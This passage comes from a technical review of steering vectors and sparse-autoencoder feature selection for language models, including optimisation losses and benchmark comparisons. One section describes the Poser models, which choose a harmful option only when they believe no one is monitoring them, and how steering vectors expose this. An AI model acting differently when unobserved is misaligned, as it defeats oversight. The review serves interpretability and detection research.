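because a small change in $v$ changes every activation by $\alpha$ times as much. The optimiser moves $v$ a short way in this direction, shortens it if it exceeds $c$, and repeats. As Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) show in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, the vector can move in any direction of the activation space. Training a bias inside the layer would be more restrictive, because the gradient would first pass through more of the layer's own computation.

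### Vectors from a single example

Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) trained each vector on one prompt. Dunefsky's post about the paper, *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, describes three versions of the method. Promotion steering raises the probability of a target reply, suppression steering lowers it, and mixed steering promotes one reply while suppressing another.

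Dunefsky accepts that a difference in means takes little compute and works well when contrasting examples are available. But a developer who suspects a model of deception may have no examples of its bad behaviour, because nobody knows which prompts would trigger it. Dunefsky objects to SAE features because the dictionary may not contain the right one, citing findings that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learn different features, and that SAEs trained for a chat model on ordinary pretraining text can miss the model's refusal direction.

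Dunefsky and Cohan tested this method on Poser, a set of 24 models that other researchers had trained on fictional scenarios with a harmful and a benign option. Half of the models always choose the benign option, while the other half, the deceptive models, choose it only when the prompt implies that someone is monitoring them. Poser's creators had tried a difference-in-means vector computed only from prompts on which both kinds of model behave well. Both adding and subtracting this vector made the deceptive models choose the harmful option.

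Dunefsky and Cohan trained vectors at layer 10 of one deceptive model, each on a single prompt that normally gets a benign answer. Adding the best vector changed 93.4% of the model's benign answers on the test prompts, and subtracting it changed 83.4% of the harmful ones. The reverse operations changed far fewer answers. Subtracting the vector changed 1.1% of the benign answers, and adding it changed 15.9% of the harmful ones. This is strong generalisation from one example, but it comes from one model, a choice between two options, and the best of several vectors. The results varied with the training prompt, though the median vector of length 15 did well.

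At later layers, the search found a vector that reversed the model's answer on every prompt. On a single training prompt with a benign answer, "choose the harmful option" and "choose the opposite option" require the same output, so both satisfy the objective equally well. Testing the vector on other prompts is the only way to tell which behavior it causes.

The results for refusal were less consistent. The best of 24 vectors for Gemma-2-2B-it worked on nearly all test requests, but most did clearly worse, even though all had the same training settings. Vectors trained on different examples also had very low cosine similarity, in this and other tests. A single target reply puts few constraints on a vector with 2,304 entries, so many different vectors can satisfy the objective, and their effects on other prompts may differ. Dunefsky suggests checking each vector on a few validation prompts,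 which was enough to find a good one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

A third experiment shows that suppressing a phrase can leave the behaviour in place. If someone starts Gemma-2-2B-it's reply with the claim that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, the model tends to continue with "Just kidding!" and a correction. The optimised vectors removed such phrases, but the model then switched to the correct facts without comment. The optimisation may not be at fault, because Dunefsky and Cohan found that the base model gave text that kept up the fiction a far lower probability than text that suddenly switched to the truth.

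### Preference losses

Cao and colleagues compare two complete replies to the same question instead of promoting one. Their method, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), adapts direct preference optimisation, a common way of fine-tuning a model on pairs of better and worse replies. For a wanted reply $r^+$ and its opposite $r^-$, define

$$\Delta(v) = \log\frac{p_v(r^+\mid x)}{p_0(r^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_v(r^-\mid x)}{p_0(r^-\mid x)}$$

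which measures how far the vector has shifted the balance towards the wanted reply, compared with the original model $p_0$. Apart from a constant factor, BiPO minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta(v)) - \log\sigma(-\beta\,\Delta(-v))$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The first term trains the vector to favour the wanted reply when added. The second trains it to favour the opposite reply when subtracted.

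Cao and colleagues had GPT-4 rate, from 1 to 4, how strongly Llama-2-7b-chat's replies showed a given persona. The average for power-seeking was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. BiPO gave a wider range of control than contrastive activation addition on all four personas tested. The vectors also worked on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2, one of them for Chinese. Steering at the same strength changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by at most half a percentage point. The researchers also show replies at double strength, but they don't report MMLU results for it.

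*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) applied BiPO to models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to make them seek or avoid a relationship with the user. The researchers trained 32 vectors at 16 layers across the two models, and middle layers worked best.

The comparison with $p_0$ is a weak safeguard against side effects, because it applies only to the training questions and mainly determines when the training pressure fades. Suppose the original model gives an ordinary reply a log-probability of −60 and the wanted reply −200. A vector that lowers the first by 30 and raises the second by 30 gives $\Delta = 60$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the weight on further progress is then only about 1/200 of its initial size. But the log-probabilities are now −90 and −170, so the model would still almost never write the wanted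 reply.

This example supports the suspicion of Wu, Yu and colleagues that BiPO stays too close to the original model for drastic changes, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in answers about programming. Their alternative, reference-free preference steering (RePS), uses

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|r^+|}\log p_v(r^+\mid x) - \frac{1}{|r^-|}\log p_v(r^-\mid x)$$

where $|r|$ is the number of tokens in a reply, and minimises $-\log\sigma(\Delta^+)$. The weight $\beta^+$ is the gap between the two log-probabilities in the original model, or 1 if the gap is smaller. A second term covers suppression. It removes the part of each activation that points along $v$, then trains the model to prefer the ordinary reply.

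In the example, $\beta^+$ would be 140. If both replies have 100 tokens, $\Delta^+$ starts at about −279 and the training pressure stays at full strength. The wanted reply also counts 140 times as much as the ordinary one, so when the wanted reply is very improbable, the formula comes close to just maximising its likelihood. This may explain why Wu, Yu and colleagues found that RePS vectors point in much the same directions as vectors trained on likelihood alone.

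Training each vector on 72 pairs of replies took five to eight minutes. On AxBench, a steering benchmark scored from 0 to 2, the vectors at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B averaged 0.892 with RePS, 0.788 with plain likelihood and 0.217 with BiPO. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BiPO, which trained at a single strength, while the other two trained at strengths drawn at random from a range. The researchers found that this made results more reliable. On the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 models, RePS led plain likelihood by only 0.01 and 0.04, and repeated runs can differ by up to 0.05.

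RePS is more convincing at suppressing a style when the user tries to override the suppression. The researchers told Gemma-3-27B to avoid certain styles, such as using hashtags, and then had the user demand them. The RePS vectors scored 0.734 out of 2 for suppression, compared with 0.275 for an instruction at the start of the prompt. Unlike an instruction, which a user can argue against, the vector stays in place whatever the prompt contains.

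### One vector that detects and steers

Rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1), from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, adds a constraint to plain likelihood. The same vector $w$, of length one, has to detect the concept as well as produce it. Its reading at position $i$ is

$$a_i = \max(0,\; h_i\cdot w)$$

During training, the edit adds $w$ to every activation, with a strength equal to the average of the $k$ largest readings in the text. The loss is

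$$-\sum_t \log p_w(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\sum_{i\notin \text{top }k} a_i$$

where $y$ is a response that contains the concept. Suppose $k = 2$ and the readings at four positions are 4, 2, 0.5 and 0. The edit then adds $3w$ everywhere, and the penalty is $0.5\lambda$. A vector that responds weakly to everything incurs a large penalty, so training favours one that responds strongly at a few positions.

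ReFT-r1 detected concepts about as well as a difference in means. Averaged over four layers, ReFT-r1 had an AUROC of 0.938 and the difference in means had 0.942, where AUROC is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it. ReFT-r1 also steered far better than the study's vector trained on likelihood alone, which scored 0.024 on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. But the RePS study got 0.788 on that layer with the same loss, using randomly drawn strengths and a new search for good settings, so the training procedure can evidently matter more than the choice of loss.

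### Promoting a token everywhere

A vector can raise the probability of a target reply without changing what the text is about. Suppose the target is the single word "wedding", treated here as one token, and training raises its probability from 0.001 to 0.1. The required change in its logit, relative to all the others, is

$$\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} - \ln\frac{0.001}{0.999} \approx 4.7$$

A vector can raise the odds of "wedding" by making a wedding the model's topic, or by adding 4.7 to the word's logit at every position in every text, which multiplies its odds by 111. The objective gives both the same score.

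In a text about tax law, the word "wedding" might have a probability of 0.0001 at each position. The second vector raises that to about 0.011, so the chance that the word appears at least once in 100 tokens rises from 1% to about 67%. If it did appear, a test that counted wedding words would record a success, although the text would still be about tax law. The increase in probability is much larger where the word was already plausible. After "She bought a dress for the", a probability of 0.01 would become 0.53.

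The gradient can lead straight to this solution. At the last layer, ignoring the final normalisation, it equals the target token's output direction minus the average output direction of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities, so following it promotes the token directly. When the vector is added at an earlier layer, later layers can turn it into a change of subject, but the residual stream also carries the vector itself to the output, so direct promotion remains possible.

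Some evidence suggests that optimised vectors do more than make particular words likely. Dunefsky and Cohan wrote the opening words of their Llama vector's target reply directly into the model's response. This changed the model's behaviour far less often than the vector did, so the vector's effect can't come only from making those words likely. When Wu, Yu and colleagues steered too strongly towards joyful text, the vector trained on likelihood produced fragments such as "joyful, delightful", while the RePS vector produced broken but recognisable phrases about moments of joy. They report the same contrast for all concepts and conclude that RePS learns directions for sequences, not single words. However, both kinds of vector promote similar tokens when multiplied directly by the model's output weights, and their fluency ratings follow similar trends.

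### Guarding against it

Token promotion helps less when the targets are whole replies. Suppose a 40-token reply about a wedding contains the word "wedding" twice. Promoting that word as above raises the log-probability by about 9.2 at those two positions and lowers it by about 0.4 in total at the other 38. This is still a net gain, but it doesn't make "bride", "guests" or "venue" more likely. A vector that changes the subject to weddings makes all of these words more likely, so it should work better than token promotion when the targets are many replies that use different words.

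Long targets reward one wording over equally good alternatives. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), which optimises vectors to make a model's final answers correct, reduces this problem by using the model's own expression as the target whenever it is valid. It also trains on many examples and selects the vector by its loss on validation data. It then tests separately whether the model's newly generated answers improve, since raising the probability of a prepared answer does not guarantee that they will.

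Using several prompts helps to rule out vectors that reverse the answer or exploit some other peculiarity of a single example. The prompts need to differ in the answer the original model gives, because if it gives the benign answer to all of them, a vector that reverses the answer still satisfies the objective.

Limiting the vector's length reduces how far it can push any logit and keeps the activations closer to their usual range. But the limit applies equally to useful and useless directions, and a strict one can prevent the intended effect. Wu, Arora and colleagues found it hard to steer with a vector trained on likelihood when they fixed its length at one.

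The most direct guard is the KL penalty from the general output objective, which penalizes changes in the model's predictions on neutral prompts. BiPO, RePS and ReFT-r1 all lack this term. It would penalize token promotion, but how strongly depends on the prompts. In the tax law text, the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_v)$ is only about 0.01 per position, because it weights each token by its original probability and "wedding" was unlikely there. After "She bought a dress for the", it is about 0.7. The best neutral prompts are therefore those where the promoted words are plausible but unwanted. Reversing the divergence to $\mathrm{KL}(p_v\,\|\,p_0)$ would raise the tax law penalty about fourfold, because it weights each token by its steered probability.

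Wu, Yu and colleagues object to staying close to the original model. Their objection is a good argument against a KL penalty on the training prompts, but not against one on prompts where the behaviour should stay the same. Arithmetic questions are a natural choice if the model should flatter users only when they ask for an opinion, but no such prompts exist if it should mention weddings in every answer. Morise's limit on drift from a reference set of texts serves the same purpose for features, using firing rates instead of predictions.

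### What a person can inspect before use

A feature objective gives a list of predicted feature changes, with a description of each feature. Chalnev and colleagues built EffectVis, a browser tool for exploring such lists. For any feature, it shows which other features become more active when someone steers with it, and which features make it more active when someone steers with them. A user can look for unwanted changes before deploying a vector, but the list's reliability depends on the feature descriptions and the predictions.

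A vector chosen by an output objective comes without labels. To check it, the user can read the training replies, measure probabilities on chosen prompts, and list the tokens that the vector promotes directly at the output. These checks don't require interpreting features, but they reveal a side effect only if someone thinks of a prompt that triggers it. With ReFT-r1, the user can also look up the texts where the vector gives high readings.

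Researchers can still inspect a vector by a different measure from the one they used to choose it. The effect approximator in SAE-TS accepts any vector for its layer, so a researcher could optimise a vector on output probabilities and then read its predicted feature effects. Researchers can also choose a vector by its feature effects and then measure how it changes the output probabilities.

### Combining the two

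He and colleagues' SAE-SSV already combined a feature objective with a language-modelling loss. Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, use the BiPO loss but learn a vector $v$ of changes to feature activities:

$$h' = \mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{Enc}(h) + \alpha v)\big) + \big(h - \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(h))\big)$$

Enc and Dec are the SAE's encoder and decoder, ReLU sets negative activities to zero, and the last term adds back the reconstruction error. The main experiments adapt Gemma-2-2B to the customs of different countries that share a language. In the training runs shown, YaPO's loss fell below 0.1 within 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600.

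On questions about Brazil, Mozambique and Portugal, YaPO averaged 41.7%, BiPO 28.9% and a difference in means 41.0%. For this group, using the feature space greatly improved the optimised vector, but only brought it level with the much simpler difference in means. Bounhar and colleagues describe their vectors as interpretable, and each entry does correspond to a feature. But the loss depends only on output probabilities, with no penalty on the number of features that change and no term for their effects on the generated text.

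*DSPA* (2026) uses preference data to work out which features control the reply for a given set of prompt features, then edits those features directly instead of training a steering vector.

Chalnev and colleagues proposed combining the approaches more closely by adapting BiPO to optimise vectors towards desired feature effects. No version of this seems to have been published. It could be built by generating pairs of replies, running them through the unedited model, and preferring the reply with more wedding-feature activity and less change in unrelated features. BiPO could then train on those pairs as usual. The features would determine which reply is preferred, but the gradient would come from the output probabilities, so the encoder's thresholds would not block it.

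## Choosing which feature to steer by its effect on the output

Training a vector on output probabilities gives up the labelled directions of a dictionary. A researcher can keep them by considering only an SAE's decoder directions and choosing which one to steer with by its effect on the model's output. Arad and colleagues proposed this after SAE features had performed much worse than most other methods on the steering benchmark AxBench. They partly attributed the poor results to the habit of choosing features by their descriptions.

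### Input features and output features

An input feature, in Arad and colleagues' terms, mainly detects a pattern in the text, while an output feature mainly changes which tokens the model writes. To tell them apart, the researchers first work out which tokens a feature's decoder direction promotes directly:

$$s_j = W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(d_j)$$

Here LN is the model's final normalisation, and $W_U$ holds the weights that turn the last activation into one logit per token. The calculation leaves out the layers between the feature's layer and the final normalisation. The 20 tokens with the highest values make up the feature's token list.

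The input score measures how well this list matches the text that activates the feature. The researchers take up to 100 passages in which the feature is strongly active, find the token in each where it is most active, and calculate the share of these tokens that are on the list.

One feature at layer 8 has an input score of 0.82. It fires on "primary", and its direction also points to various spellings of that word. When the researchers amplified it strongly after "She saw a", the model mostly repeated "school", as if it had just read "primary". At medium strength, the model wrote about a teacher. Arad and colleagues count the medium-strength result as no effect, although it may be a weaker form of the same behavior. The month feature that makes the model write the digits of years behaves similarly.

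The hair feature, at layer 22, is the opposite case. Its input score is zero, so the tokens that activate it most are not on its list. But the list consists of words for hair, and amplifying the feature produced the girl with messy hair. The feature presumably activates where a mention of hair is likely to come next.

### The output score

To find features of the second kind, Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," and raise the feature's activity by ten times the largest feature activity on that prompt. They then look up the token from the feature's list that ranks highest in the model's predictions. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the output score is

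$$S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

The factor in brackets makes almost no difference. A token of rank $r$ has a probability of at most $1/r$, so the factor can lower $P$ by at most $1/|V|$, or about 0.000004 with Gemma's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens. The output score is therefore almost equal to the rise in probability of the most likely token on the list. A score of 0.01 means that very strong steering made one of 20 tokens about 1% likely.

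On a neutral prompt, the unsteered probability is close to zero for nearly every list, so one pass through the steered model is enough. Arad and colleagues needed about six seconds per feature on one GPU. At that rate, scoring a dictionary of 16,384 features takes about 27 hours, which is far less computation than generating the billion or so tokens of text used for SAE-TS.

The researchers scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses. Features in the layers between score low on both. The few features that score high on both often produce words that go with the word on their list. For example, a feature for "contact" filled the text with "lenses".

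The definition of the output score explains part of the layer pattern. A direction added near the end of the model reaches the output almost unchanged, so it promotes the words on its own list. Later layers can turn a direction added at layer 8 into a change of subject, expressed in words that are not on the list, which the score would miss. A feature can also get a full score just by promoting a word, as it can under an output objective with a single-word target. A high score is a reason to try a feature, but judging whether it steers well requires longer texts.

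### How much of the gain comes from the filter

In their first test, Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 sentence openings and counted how many tokens from the feature's token list appeared in the generated text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text without a filter and 1.1 to 1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. Dropping features at random made no difference, but keeping only features from later layers, without using the output score, raised the average to about 0.8. Because the count and the output score use the same token list, the test shows that a feature which promotes its list after one prompt also does so after others. It doesn't show that the text is about what the feature's description names.

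AxBench is a more independent test because a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Arad and colleagues tested 1,000 concept-feature pairs from layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, and report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores in AxBench. They also ran the test without a filter, and comparing their two runs shows how much of the improvement comes from filtering.

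| Average score, 0 to 2 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Gain before any filtering | 0.102 | 0.247 |
| Gain from the filter | 0.253 | 0.083 |

The filter multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Three-quarters of the total gain at layer 31 appeared before the researchers removed any features. They suggest that this early gain may be due to the new instructions they sampled or to an unstable judge. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

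Nobody reran the other methods under these conditions, which weakens the comparison with them. Arad and colleagues conclude that filtered features are the best method that edits activations at layer 31, where ReFT-r1 scored 0.401. If the new setup would also have raised ReFT-r1's score, that lead could disappear. They also leave out LoReFT, a trained edit of the activations that scored 0.764. They say that filtered features reach 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20. That percentage fits a comparison with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that scored 0.602, but ReFT-r1 and LoReFT scored higher, at 0.630 and 0.777.

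Filtering also removes concepts, which is a larger problem. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so dropping the feature drops the concept from the average, while the other methods had to steer towards all of the concepts. In the first test, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features, and the AxBench result uses a threshold ten times as high. The filter does not change any vector, so the average over the full set of concepts at layer 20 is still 0.293. Users can learn from the output score which concepts the dictionary can steer towards, which is valuable to know in advance. But the score would improve steering towards a given concept only if the dictionary had several features for that concept. A fairer comparison would score ReFT-r1 and the other methods on the concepts that remain after filtering.

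### Interpretable features are not necessarily useful ones

If descriptions are a poor guide to steering, the reason may be that some are inaccurate. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs whose features have more accurate descriptions steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three small models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. For each sampled feature, a language model wrote a description and then used it to predict which of 14 new passages would activate the feature. The interpretability score is the share of correct predictions. Ten of the 14 passages are random, so a judge that always answered "none" would usually score about 71%. The researchers then steered with 100 features from each SAE and scored the results as AxBench does.

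The SAEs' interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298. This is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The more interpretable SAE of a pair therefore also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and absent among those with hundreds of active features per token.

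They then looked for a better way to pick features. Their criterion, the change in token confidence, measures how much amplifying a feature alters the model's certainty about the next token. In the version they settled on, it is

$$\Delta C = \log p_{\max}^{\text{unsteered}} - \log p_{\max}^{\text{steered}}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the likeliest token. If amplifying a feature raises this from 0.2 to 0.8, $\Delta C$ is −1.39. If it lowers it to 0.02, $\Delta C$ is 2.30. Features with extreme values in either direction are candidates. Unlike the output score, the criterion does not depend on which token becomes more likely, so it can't separate a feature that produces its concept from one that produces something else with equal force.

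| Average steering score, 0 to 2 | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled features | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang, Hu and colleagues report that their criterion, token confidence, improves on the output score by 52.52%. By the scores in the table, the improvement is 41%, 37% and 13% on the three models, or about 30% on average. The published figure appears to come from subtracting percentage gains instead of comparing the scores themselves. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, selecting features by token confidence raised the score by 146% over all sampled features, and selecting them by output score raised it by 75%, a gap of 71 percentage points. The gap averages 52.52 points over the three models. On Gemma-2-9B, the output score did better than token confidence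 for two of the five architectures, and far better for one of them (0.389 against 0.143).

Even the 30% is uncertain because of how they chose the final features. For each SAE, they formed up to 18 sets of features with extreme values, some containing a single feature, measured how well each set steered, and kept the best. Steering scores vary a great deal between features, so the best of many small sets would beat the average of 100 features even if token confidence were irrelevant. They also used the output score to choose sets of the same size, but unless they kept the best of as many of those sets, the comparison favours their own criterion.

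After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Wang, Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the gap widens among the most useful features. But the steering score now covers only the few selected features, while the interpretability score is still an average over 100 features of the SAE. That mismatch alone would probably lower the correlation.

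A simpler test is more convincing. Steering with only the most interpretable tenth of the features lowered the score by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but raised it by 10% on Qwen. An accurate description might not help because a feature that fires on one particular word is easy to describe and predict, but is often an input feature. The sample includes features for the word "from" and for angle brackets in mathematical notation, which would be hard to fit naturally into an answer to an everyday question.

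### Labels from people instead of a language model

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, kept the output score but replaced the descriptions. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law and sports, where users tag their own posts with words such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they checked whether the feature is active on a larger share of the tokens in posts with the tag. They measured the match with a version of the F1 score, which combines how many tagged posts the feature finds with how many of its finds are correct:

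$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + c\,FP + FN}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct finds, false alarms and misses. $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and the researchers set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $c$ is about 10, so a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss. This weighting favours features that are rarely active on anything except the tagged subject.

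Jørgensen and Hansen then removed tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. They tuned the steering strength separately for each match, trying 20 strengths on 20 instructions, and used cross-validation so that the answers used to choose a strength were not also used to score it. This tuning was more thorough than that of Arad and colleagues, who used five instructions per concept.

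On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, steering with the features for several forums scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, which was about 0.6 out of 2. Prompting scored about 1.07 in AxBench. Prompting did even better with the new labels, possibly because a tag is easier to understand than a machine-written description, and it stayed ahead of steering. The gap nearly closed when Jørgensen and Hansen scored only how well the output expressed the concept. The labels are therefore mostly right, and steering loses points on fluency and on following the instruction. For example, when asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model steered with the "China" feature recommended sights in Beijing.

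The paper's results don't establish the claim in its full title that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines". Prompting, the simplest baseline, did better than the features. The features matched LoRA on some forums, but the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, and the researchers didn't train LoRA on the tags. China, dinosaurs and alcohol are probably easier to bring into an answer than many of AxBench's concepts. The features scored well above AxBench's difference in means (0.322 and 0.158), but those scores also come from AxBench's concepts. A difference in means computed on the tags would have been the natural comparison, because anyone with 50 tagged posts and plenty of untagged ones can compute it directly. The method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well.

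The study still gives some support for steering with features. Jørgensen and Hansen found that removing the output-score filter lowered the results only modestly, so features that closely match a human label often steer towards it even without the filter. These features also did better than random ones when the original machine-written descriptions were used for both. The weak link between interpretability and steering that Wang, Hu and colleagues found may therefore apply to one automated measure of interpretability more than to interpretability in general. To match a tag, a feature must track a subject across whole posts, which is stricter than requiring it to fire predictably on one word.

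### Features that go along with success

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) instead chooses features whose activity correlates with correct answers. It records each feature's activity while the model writes answers to a set of questions, then selects the feature in each layer with the highest positive correlation. To steer the model, it adds each selected feature's decoder direction, scaled to the feature's average strength on correct answers. A stricter version keeps only the features that improve results on validation questions.

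The second step removed many features. On Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of 31 features passed for refusing harmful requests, but only 5 of 31 passed for a hard multiple-choice exam. Correlation with success evidently doesn't reliably predict what a feature does when amplified, and how well it predicts this depends on the task. On Gemma-2-2B, steering with the unchecked features lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 54% to an average of 40%, with wide variation between runs, while the checked features scored 53%. But on this model the unchecked features did better than the checked ones on refusal (74% against 66%) and on MMLU (55.5% against 54.7%, from 52.2% without steering).

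On MMLU, a difference in means reached 55.1%, within the noise of the best result, so the dictionary made little difference. Cho and colleagues found that the features selected for multiple-choice tasks mainly concern structured output, so some of the gain may come from answering in the expected format rather than from improved knowledge.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several methods and tasks, that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering. Dictionaries often split one concept into several narrower features, and related features that a ranking leaves out can be about as effective as the top-ranked ones.

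### Letting AI agents search the dictionary

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents a dictionary of 131,072 features for Gemma-2-9B-IT and asked them to find a feature for each of 20 concepts, such as text in Portuguese. The agents could write test passages and see which features became active, but they could not steer the model before submitting a feature, so activity was their only evidence. The researchers then compared each submission with a reference feature chosen by experts.

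The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for how well its features separated texts with the concept from similar texts without it, close to the experts' 98.9. On steering, the best agent score was 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts. The steering score measures how much a feature raises a judge's rating of the target concept above the rating achieved by the unsteered model or a random vector of the same length, as a percentage of the full scale. Part of the steering gap arises because some expert features came from public steering presets and were already known to steer well, while the agents had no such information.

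How strongly a feature responded to a concept was also a poor predictor of how well it steered. Claude Opus 5's features ranked highest by activity on the target texts, scoring 75 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 52, but Sol's steered slightly better (30.2 to 29.0). Letting agents steer with a few candidate features before submitting would show how much of the gap a simple output check can close.

### What this means for a feature objective

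The studies above test decoder directions as steering vectors. A feature objective also needs features to measure, and the best features for measuring may not be the best for steering. For example, the month feature is a poor vector for producing months, but it could be a good detector of months in a finished text.

SAE-TS uses the target feature to read the generated text and a separate vector to steer. Input features are well suited to reading text, so a low output score is no reason to reject a target in SAE-TS. Arad and colleagues' finding that few features have both high input and high output scores even supports this design, because a method that reads and steers with the same feature has few good candidates. No study seems to have tested this argument by comparing SAE-TS on targets with high and low output scores.

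An objective that measures features at the edited layer is much less reliable. Adding the "primary" feature's own direction would satisfy it almost immediately, but the model would write "school". Methods that select features from the statistics of existing texts run a similar risk, although spreading the edit over several features may reduce it, because some of them are likely to be output features. That could be one reason why DESSIRT steered well without measuring the output. For these methods, computing an output score for every candidate is a safeguard that takes little compute, but the objective then no longer depends only on features.

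When features are chosen by their effect on the output, the dictionary only supplies the candidates. A search over the whole activation space includes every decoder direction, so if it finds the best vector, that vector will score at least as well on the same objective as the best feature. Any reason to stay within the dictionary must therefore be something other than a better score. A feature needs no training examples of its own, and it comes with a label that a person can check. It may also disturb less of the model's other behaviour, but none of these selection criteria measures that.

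## Steering without an autoencoder

Someone who wants a model to write about weddings can name the concept in a prompt or collect texts that contain it. An SAE learns its dictionary without either kind of information, so the user then has to find a feature that happens to fit. Methods that start from a description or from examples should therefore steer better towards a known concept. Most direct comparisons confirm this, but these simpler methods vary so much in effectiveness that the choice among them matters a great deal.

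### What each control needs

Prompting needs only a sentence of text and no access to the model's internals, so it works through any API. An instruction also lets the model fit the concept to the request, for example by mentioning a wedding in one paragraph of an answer about tax law, whereas a steering vector usually pushes equally at every token. But an instruction takes up room in every prompt and covers only what someone can put into words. Users can also argue the model out of following it, which is how Gemma-3-27B came to use styles that its instructions had banned.

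A prompt has no strength setting. *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Stein and colleagues, 2025) starts from findings that steering often does worse than a plain instruction. Its method keeps the instruction and boosts the attention the model gives to it.

Computing a difference in means requires texts with and without the property, one pass through the model per text, and access to the activations, which most commercial APIs don't offer. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a similar method that uses the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most, instead of their average. Both methods take little computation, but the resulting vector can fail without warning. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier work in which difference-in-means vectors moved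 30–50% of inputs away from the intended behaviour. In its own tests, the vector had the wrong sign at most layers on three of four tasks. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) concludes that users can expect these vectors to work only on the kind of data that produced them.

Choosing the strength takes more work than computing the vector. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) first picks the layer where steering changes the behaviour most on validation data, then looks for the strength that gives the largest change without violating limits on lost ability. It measures the size of an edit as

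$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\, m_\ell}{r_\ell}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the average length of the steering vectors at layer $\ell$ and $r_\ell$ is the typical length of an activation there. If the vectors have length 10, a strength of 2 is a 20% edit at a layer where activations have length 100, but only a 5% edit where they have length 400.

A linear probe scores an activation $h$ as $\sigma(w\cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training one requires labelled examples and a short fit. Probes are mainly used for detection, which only requires reading activations, but the weights $w$ can also serve as a steering vector.

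Light finetuning needs examples of the desired replies, gradients, and access to the weights or activations. LoRA, the most common form, keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices, $W' = W + BA$. At rank 4, LoRA trains 28,672 numbers instead of 12.8 million for a square matrix of width 3,584, the length of an activation in Gemma-2-9B. Each behaviour needs its own training run and stored matrices, and the user cannot tell from the matrices what else has changed. LoReFT, the other light method in the comparisons below, learns an edit that depends on the activation being edited, unlike a fixed steering vector.

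### AxBench

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to test these controls and SAE features on the same concepts. They took the concepts from machine-written descriptions of SAE features, so every concept has a feature that is supposed to match it. There are 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses to ordinary instructions, working the concept into each answer. The Gemma model itself wrote another 72 responses without being asked to include the concept. The training data cost less than $0.00006 per example, or under a cent per concept.

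In the steering test, the model answers everyday instructions that have nothing to do with the concept. The overall score for each answer is the harmonic mean of the judge's ratings for the concept ($c$), the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$), each 0, 1 or 2:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

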